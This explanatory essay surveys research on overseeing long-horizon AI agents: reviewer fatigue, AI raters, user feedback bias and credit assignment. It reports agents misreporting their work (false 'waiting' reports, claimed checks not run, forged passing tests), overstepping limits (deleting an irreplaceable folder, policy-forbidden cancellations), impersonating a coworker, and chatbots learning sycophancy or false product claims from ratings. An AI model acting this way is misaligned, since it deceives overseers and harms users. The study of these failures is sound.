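Reading a full run is slow. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use runs that averaged 33 steps and reached 200 at the longest. If each step took half a minute to review, the average run would take about 17 minutes and the longest 100 minutes.

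A summary is quicker to read, but it is usually based on the agent's own account of what happened. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone reading a summary based on those reports would have thought the agent had asked Alex and was waiting, and would have missed both mistakes.

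Cutting the record short can also remove a fact the reviewer needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model checked a customer-service agent's actions but saw only the first 800 characters of each message. The model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status, which was in the full record at character 950.

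### Pizza, tuna and aquarium passes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They first asked participants to run three everyday tasks at the same time. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
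|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Anyone who looked in the cart could have seen this, but mistakes in the other tasks were harder to see. In the recipe task, the agent usually hadn't scrolled down to the section with the missing recipes.

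In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which also affects the price.

These counts measure what the person and the agent achieved together, so they include errors that people noticed but either couldn't fix or were willing to accept. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

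Nine of the 12 participants complained that the record was wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. The researchers therefore designed three shorter displays and asked 12 people, eight of them from the earlier study, to judge finished answers. People caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short explanation linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

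Each display came with its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. People also took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with six and a half with the others. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

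### What 12 people can establish

The interface in the last study combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

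| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results, with a small correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so g is about two-thirds, which is between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). If the times follow a bell curve, about 74% of the reviews with the new interface would be faster than the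 average review with the old one.

The interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the results don't rule out that the interface helps. The interface may also have had no effect on how quickly people found errors. Only the interval for the increase in confidence excludes zero, and only by 0.01. Since the researchers compared many subsets of the results, one such result could easily be chance.

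Participants made 48 judgments with each display and got 35 right with the ordinary record and 37 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers.

The new interface may have raised people's confidence because it put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent recorded as complete. The researchers prepared these marks by hand but followed the agent's account, so requirements wrongly recorded as complete still got check marks.

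### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in a coding agent's code, which let them trace where each review went wrong. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with the agent. The agent's first version was correct for two of the functions. Another two had a blatant defect, which failed the automatic checks and was explained in a comment. The last two had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

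People readily noticed the blatant defects, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

| How the review of a silent defect ended | Cases |
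|---|---|
| The person relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| They made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| They recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had therefore made some effort to check the code, but in 29 of the 43 failures they never tested anything specific to the task. Wang and colleagues cite the same experiment to make this point.

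Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a developer couldn't find the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were.

People who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped the others. Programming skill seems to matter more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave agents long tasks did no better than people who rarely did.

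The most encouraging result is that people improved. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and better understood the results.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the older research on automation complacency.

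The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Each task was also a single function, and a reviewer of a large change would have many more places to look.

### Approving one action at a time

An agent can also ask for approval before each action, so that its user makes one decision at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

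A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does, and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would reject it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

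This is more direct evidence that checking gets worse with repetition than any of the studies of people reading long answers provides, but it doesn't show why. The testers may have grown tired or learned to expect harmless commands. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

Anthropic used these results to argue for a change to its own product that replaces most approval requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

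None of this shows that a person who reads every request carefully would do worse than the automated check. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and said the check doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Even a careful reader may not be able to judge a command in isolation. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on its contents, which the request may not show.

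### What the final result leaves out

In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest folder it could find and carried on. The benchmark scored the task as solved, even though the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation were lost.

Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. In a safety audit, they found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the tasks required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. Some of these actions were in runs that the benchmarks had scored as solved.

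That is at most one run in 39, and the count is uncertain because AI models made the final safety judgments, which often conflicted. The researchers also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

Looking at how a run ended doesn't help much with failures either. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct by itself, and the trouble had usually started earlier. Many of the 6,967 mistakes in these two kinds of run followed from previous ones. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3% of the time in software engineering and 5% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40% of the time in software engineering and 58% in computer use.

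Judging an agent by its individual steps can also mislead. Software agents still solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, because failing tests and error messages showed them what to fix. A reviewer who rejected every run with a bad step would reject many that succeeded. In computer use, where agents got less useful feedback, they solved only 19% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake.

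People can find the step where an agent went wrong if that is their whole job. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, using software made for the purpose. Their agreement was good for such long records, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step it was. AI raters did much worse. The researchers tested six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and the best found the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A small model that the researchers trained for this job did better, and newer models may too.

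### Finding the line that matters

A reviewer often wouldn't need outside information to spot the problem. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. An AI model labeled all the runs, and the researchers have not yet had people check the labels, so the percentages are provisional.

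A tool that found such passages could save reviewers a lot of reading. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built one for software projects. It splits the record into small pieces, each linked to its source, and groups the request, action and response that belong to the same activity. A monitor (an AI model that watches another agent's work) then reads the grouped record and lists the decisions the user should verify, with the evidence for each. One such decision might be changing a test to accept answers with a similar meaning instead of only exact matches. The program would still run, but its scores would mean something different.

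The researchers tested this on eight models. One set of tests used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, and the monitor saw only the record up to that point. In most tests, the monitors were better at identifying important decisions and finding the evidence with the tool than with the original record.

This shows that the tool helps AI monitors, but the researchers offered five case studies instead of measuring whether people catch more errors with it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also linked claims to evidence, and their participants missed as many wrong answers as before.

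### A consistent AI rater and a simple rule

AI raters can read every step without getting tired, but their verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. Im tested an AI rater (GPT-4.1-mini) on conversations with customer-service agents that could change an airline's or a shop's database. The rater read each transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The benchmark scores each conversation mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Over 2,160 conversations, the rater gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's score only 56.2% of the time.

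The AI rater was consistent largely because it passed almost every conversation. Im's figures imply a pass rate of 95.6%. A rater that passed every conversation would have matched the benchmark 53.4% of the time. The AI rater's agreement with the benchmark, corrected for chance, is a kappa of only about 0.07.

The worst errors were changes that the company's policy forbade. In one conversation, the agent canceled a reservation at the customer's request even though the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the AI rater passed it. Two people labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes, all of which the AI rater passed.

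A simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one caught all 11 forbidden changes. It couldn't have missed any, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none and the people judged it wrong. A fairer test is all 53 conversations in which the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them. In most of the others, the agent made a change that the task called for but got the details or timing wrong.

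The rule also works only if someone has specified in advance whether a change is appropriate. The benchmark includes this information for every task, but a real airline can't give one answer for all cancellation requests, because its policy allows some and forbids others. Deciding which requests the policy allows is a large part of the agent's job.

A much stronger AI rater, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered fully correct.

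The people also found the task difficult, even though they had the policy, the full transcript and a list of the agent's changes. They agreed on 84% of the conversations about whether the agent had handled the request correctly, on 75% about whether its decision to change the database was right, and on only 65% about whether it had followed the policy. Agreement on the policy question rose to 74% after they met to clarify it. Im had deliberately included conversations on which the automatic methods disagreed, so these may have been harder than average.

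Narrower questions seem to be easier to judge. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, breaks each judgment into specific criteria. It reports that an AI rater based on GPT-6.1 Sol matched people's verdict on 250 of 278 sampled decisions (89.9%), with a kappa of 0.75. The rater still passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people had marked as failed. The model and the tasks both differ from Im's, so the narrower questions may not explain all of the difference in results. Specific criteria can also miss problems that few people would anticipate, such as an agent renaming its own chat account.

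## What do users' own reactions say about long tasks?

The person who asked for a piece of work knows things about it that a rater, who has only the prompt, does not. Suppose a manager wants a market report because the board is deciding whether to open an office in Lisbon. The manager can see at once that a report on Portugal as a whole is no use, and will know a month later whether the board could act on the report it received.

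Most user feedback arrives long before that month is up. If people rate an answer at all, they do so just after reading it. They usually see only one answer, so they can compare it only with an imagined alternative.

Users' choice of whether to respond also distorts the totals. If 90% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of them press thumbs-up while 5% of the dissatisfied press thumbs-down, 64% of the ratings will be positive. A developer can still compare two models by their ratings if people respond to both at the same rates. But a user who hasn't noticed a false claim on page 30 counts as satisfied, and adjusting for response rates won't reveal the error.

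### Slower, but feeling faster

The clearest evidence that users can misjudge an AI tool comes from a METR trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects that the programmers had worked on for about five years. The tasks took two hours on average. The programmers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

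The developers expected AI to reduce task time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At these rates, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, but the developers would have believed it took 80.

The developers could judge time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later recorded. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never saw because they did each task only once. They also had signs that the tools were performing poorly, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it feel quicker.

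The slowdown is out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Both results are consistent with no effect, but both probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

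Developers also seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, though it is harder to know how much time it saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

It isn't clear whether people have become better at the second judgment. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much. Part of the difference may come from low-value tasks that AI speeds up, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project didn't need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who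 had claimed at least tenfold gains on two measures of value. It could see the finished work in two of these cases, and judged both claims exaggerated.

Some problems with AI-assisted work also affect people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites records from 22,000 developers collected by the analytics company Faros AI. In those records, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change grew several times faster. The records don't prove that AI caused the extra bugs. But a developer who rates a tool right after finishing a task can't yet know about a bug that a colleague will find next week.

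### The promise of a good outcome

When people rate work before they know how it turns out, they reward the promise of a good outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in terms of two averages. If U(s) is how good outcome s is for the user, then in simplified form:

Immediate value = average of U(s) over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

Hindsight value = average of U(s) over the outcomes predicted by a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation

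A chatbot can raise the first by changing what the user believes. It can raise the second only by changing what the user does.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. The outcome scores 1 if the customer buys the cheapest suitable product, 0 if they buy nothing, and −1 if they buy a product that fails their requirement. If a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none, an honest chatbot leads to no purchase and a score of 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model is 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the customer's expected score for buying it is 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1), but the actual score is −1 because the television isn't 8K.

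Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons, with a larger AI model playing the customers. When the simulated customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real score fell below zero, because the chatbots learned to claim features that products lacked. When the customers gave feedback only after learning whether their purchase met their requirement, satisfaction and the real score both rose.

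The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two finished chatbots.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

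A developer who saw only the first row couldn't have told which chatbot was better. With about 100 people using each one, a gap of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers could easily provide hindsight here because they had a table of every product's features, but no such table exists for a five-year business strategy. A developer could simulate the strategy's outcome. The simulator's mistakes wouldn't depend on how persuasively the model had described its plan, but they could still make a bad plan look good. Hindsight also leaves out the options people didn't take. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so if a chatbot had wrongly put someone off a suitable television, that person wouldn't have found out.

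### Thumbs-up for flattery

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably made the problem worse.

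That was an early assessment, made a week after the release. OpenAI said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI is more definite about why testing failed. Before the release, it gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test relied partly on the same kind of reaction as the training and was likely to share its bias.

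OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday. It monitored user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, so users' reactions may also have helped expose the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Votes between two answers

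Public voting sites let users compare answers. On Arena, the best known, a user enters a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* says that votes between named models don't count toward the rankings.

Most users still vote early in a conversation. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site. Users cast 89% of the votes after a single prompt, and the median answer was 691 tokens (word pieces), or about a page. These votes therefore provide little direct evidence of how users judge forty-page reports.

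They do show how presentation affects choices. After accounting for other features and for which model wrote the answer, the researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%. The same increase in length raised the odds by 8%, and in variety of vocabulary by 17%. Each effect is small by itself. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time.

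Length raised the odds by 45% among short answers but only 6% among longer ones. Bold text mattered less when users voted after several turns (3%, down from 16%). Users choose whether to continue, so this drop doesn't prove that longer conversations make people more careful.

The preference for longer answers can also disappear. In *SocialArena* (2026), people compared role-playing replies using detailed criteria and had to justify each choice. The longer reply won only 51% of the time. The replies were short, however, so length had less chance to affect their choices.

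To correct for style, Arena adds it to the Bradley-Terry model. The method comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For length alone, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz)), where z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The votes determine γ, the strength of the preference for length. Dividing by the total length means that a 20-token gap matters little between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (z = 0.02) but much more between answers of 40 and 20 (z = 0.33). Similar terms cover headers, lists and bold text. The scores r then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival site that also corrects for how long answers take to load.

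Correcting for style can matter a great deal. For *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors compared the results with NVIDIA's own version. In a late round of direct comparisons, NVIDIA's version beat the top-rated agent-trained model 39 to 18, with eight undecided. But the two models' overall ratings were level after the correction.

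Since longer answers are sometimes more useful, the correction can remove credit for quality along with any bias. On Compar:IA, correcting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also had a score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the ranking's correlation with that score fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Correcting only for formatting gave 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. The correction changes what the ranking measures, but there is no good evidence that the corrected ranking measures capability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible.

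Correcting for style cannot detect false claims. In July 2026, Arena added a ranking that combines votes with labels showing whether the claims in an answer are true. Arena has labeled more than two million claims for it and gives the labels a weight of 25%. Users have to select this ranking themselves, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

Arena ranks agents by analyzing records of real sessions in which people use them for their jobs, rather than by pairwise votes. In October 2026, Arena reported on 90,000 agent sessions and found that even frontier models sometimes claimed to have made checks they hadn't. A user who believed such a claim would have had no reason to complain.

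### What users know best

Users are the better judges of whether work suits them. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks don't measure how well a model fits their workflow and style.

The researchers also had AI raters compare two models' answers from the viewpoint of a beginner programmer. One model won 3% of the comparisons on standard prompts but 77% when the prompts included the beginner's needs. It won 6% when the prompts were reworded without those needs. An AI rater's idea of a beginner may be wrong, and the students who judged such personalized prompts rarely agreed. But a rater who sees only the standard prompt could easily choose the wrong model for that beginner.

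Votes also contain useful information beyond a preference for length. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten chatbots gained on NVIDIA's version, even after the correction for style. One gained 98 points although its answers stayed about the same length. Gains with users had no clear relationship to changes on benchmarks, so the votes seem to have measured something the benchmarks missed.

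The most useful reactions to long work probably come after people have had time to use the result. The manager in the Lisbon example could say a month later which figures turned out to be wrong and which sections the board ignored. Continued use of a tool is also informative, but it shows only that people value the tool. After METR's first trial, many of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used during the trial, even though AI had slowed them down. They may have cared more about ease than speed, or still believed they were working faster. To find out whether an agent's code was any good, its developer could instead ask users how much of the code was still in the project three months later, which they can look up.

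## What does a model learn from unreliable judgments of long work?

Feedback on long work can teach a model the wrong lessons in two ways. A single judgment of a whole task, even a correct one, gives little information about which steps made the result good or bad, though training on enough judgments can show which steps matter. If raters keep missing a certain kind of flaw, training can also make that flaw more common, and collecting more judgments from the same raters won't correct this.

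### One verdict, a hundred steps

Suppose a task has H independent steps, and the agent is equally likely to do each one well, which adds 1 to the result, or badly, which subtracts 1. The variances of the steps add up, so each step accounts for 1/H of the variance in the result, or 10% in a 10-step task and 1% in a 100-step task.

Suppose a rater who never makes mistakes compares two attempts. The agent did step 7 well in only one of them, and all the other steps vary at random. The attempt with the good step 7 wins 68% of the time in a 10-step task, counting ties as half a win, but only 56% of the time in a 100-step task. A perfect verdict on the longer task is therefore about as informative about step 7 as the opinion of someone who looks at that step alone and is right 56% of the time.

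Under the rule for noisy labels, a developer would need about eight comparisons of 10-step attempts, or nearly 80 comparisons of 100-step attempts, to match one error-free judgment of step 7 alone. If the rater also got a random quarter of the verdicts wrong, the 100-step attempts would require more than 300 comparisons.

The same comparisons also provide evidence about every other step, so the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But each comparison takes longer. If a 100-step attempt takes ten times as long to read as a 10-step one, total rating time rises about a hundredfold.

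In real tasks, some steps matter more than others, and steps affect one another. An agent may ruin the result just by deleting the only copy of its data, and the verdict then carries much more information about that step. Some steps, such as running the tests before finishing, also recur across thousands of tasks, which gives a model many chances to learn their value. But one mistake often leads to another, so a bad verdict can count against steps that only followed from an earlier error.

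Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as the core bottleneck in training language models by reinforcement learning. To address this problem, *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a step's value by comparing it with other steps that agents took in the same situation, and gives the estimate less weight when later events explain most of the variation in results. This improved agents in three simulated environments.

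### How many trajectories?

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how having only one label per trajectory affects the amount of data a learner needs. In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories with H steps each. Every step earns an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the goal is the highest total. The developer will accept a total that falls short of the best possible one by up to ε. If the data include a reward for every step, the number of trajectories needed grows at least as fast as H³/ε². If each trajectory has only one label for its total, the number grows as H⁴/ε².

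Combining H rewards into a single label therefore multiplies the data needed by an extra factor of H. At these rates, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by 16 instead of 8. If the developer accepts the same percentage shortfall on the longer task, ε doubles as well, and the data needed is multiplied by 4 instead of 2. Ren and Xie proved that the extra factor is unavoidable using a very simple case, with two possible actions at each step and fully predictable consequences.

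They found the same growth with H for preference comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from constants that describe how raters respond to differences in the totals. The range of possible totals widens as tasks get longer, so those constants may add to that growth.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie had reached a more hopeful-sounding conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). They fit step rewards whose sums match the labeled totals, then train as if those rewards were real. This works if the data contain each useful action in each situation often enough, even if most sequences of actions never appear. With ten steps and two options at each, the data must cover 20 actions rather than 1,024 sequences. Under this condition, the paper proves that outcome feedback needs at most polynomially more data than process feedback. Jia and colleagues suspect that any larger gap in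 practice comes from the training algorithms. The two results are compatible because one extra factor of H is polynomial, but for a 100-step task that factor could still mean a hundred times as many trajectories.

Learning can take much more data when one failed step ruins the whole task. Ren and Xie proved that the number of labeled trajectories needed for such tasks can double with every added step. In their worst case, a learner needs at least 262,144 labeled trajectories of 20 steps to get within 12.5 percentage points of the best success rate. The data come from an agent that picks between two options roughly at random, so nearly every trajectory fails, and a failure shows only that at least one step went wrong.

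Current agents start from a much better position. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task of this kind in 36% of attempts, so it has plenty of successes to learn from. But it would complete a 200-step task only about once in 28,500 attempts.

All of these results assume that the labels are right on average, or at least that raters' choices follow the true totals.

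### Judging the steps

The obvious remedy is process feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared it with outcome feedback on grade-school mathematics. To give process feedback, raters saw a model's solution beside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers also counted imitation of human-written solutions as process feedback.

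Models trained only on final answers got about as many problems wrong (23.5%) as models trained to imitate human solutions (22.3%). But at least 12.4% of the correct answers from models trained directly on final answers alone rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

Those percentages are averages over two raters who often disagreed. Counting only the solutions that both raters marked as faulty lowers them to 2.1% and 0.5%, while counting those that either rater marked raises them to 22.8% and 7.1%. People didn't judge steps very consistently, even for grade-school mathematics with the answer at hand.

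In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, and the one trained on final answers 63.8%. Because the two models had different training data, the researchers ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models, using the large reward model instead of people to supply the labels. The models trained with process feedback again did better.

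Raters in this study stopped at the first mistake. Both kinds of feedback gave the same information about a correct solution, but the raters' feedback on a wrong one also showed where it first went wrong. Stopping at the first mistake works better for mathematical arguments, which a false step usually invalidates, than for software agents, which often recover from mistakes.

The scoring method also penalizes long work. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the reward model's estimates of the probability that each step was right. If every estimate is 99%, a 10-step solution scores 0.90 and a 100-step solution scores 0.37.

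Time is the main obstacle to using human step labels for agents. If an average computer-use run takes about 17 minutes to review, labeling 75,000 of them would take more than 20,000 hours. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyzes labeling only every k-th step as a compromise. This saves less time than it appears to if raters still have to read the steps in between.

### Step feedback without step labels

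Researchers now mostly try to get feedback on individual steps without asking people for it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long agent tasks, describes nearly all the step-feedback methods it covers as ways to do this.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with raters' step labels than with the final-answer labels they had trained on. This may be because checking the steps is the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. A model writes out its checks of a solution, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but only the prediction earns a reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical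 solutions. It beat Claude-4.7-Opus and every other trained step checker in the comparison, but not the older reasoning model o1-mini.

Another approach judges each step by its consequences. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), an AI rater sees an agent's action and what happened next, such as an error message, and scores the action. The method adds the average of several such scores to the reward for the final result. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that data-analysis agents trained only on outcome feedback stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as their attempts became less varied. They kept improving when rewards for individual steps were added.

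These methods make credit assignment easier, but a step checker can also miss some kinds of errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a reward model may favor steps that look plausible over steps that are valid, in which case the trained model learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Most of the successes also come from tasks whose answers a program can check. A step checker for market strategies would need strategies whose quality is already known.

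### Tests and checklists

A developer can avoid raters' mistakes if a program can check the work. The credit assignment problem remains, since a test suite also produces only one result for a long run. Automated checks also don't help with work that has no checkable answer.

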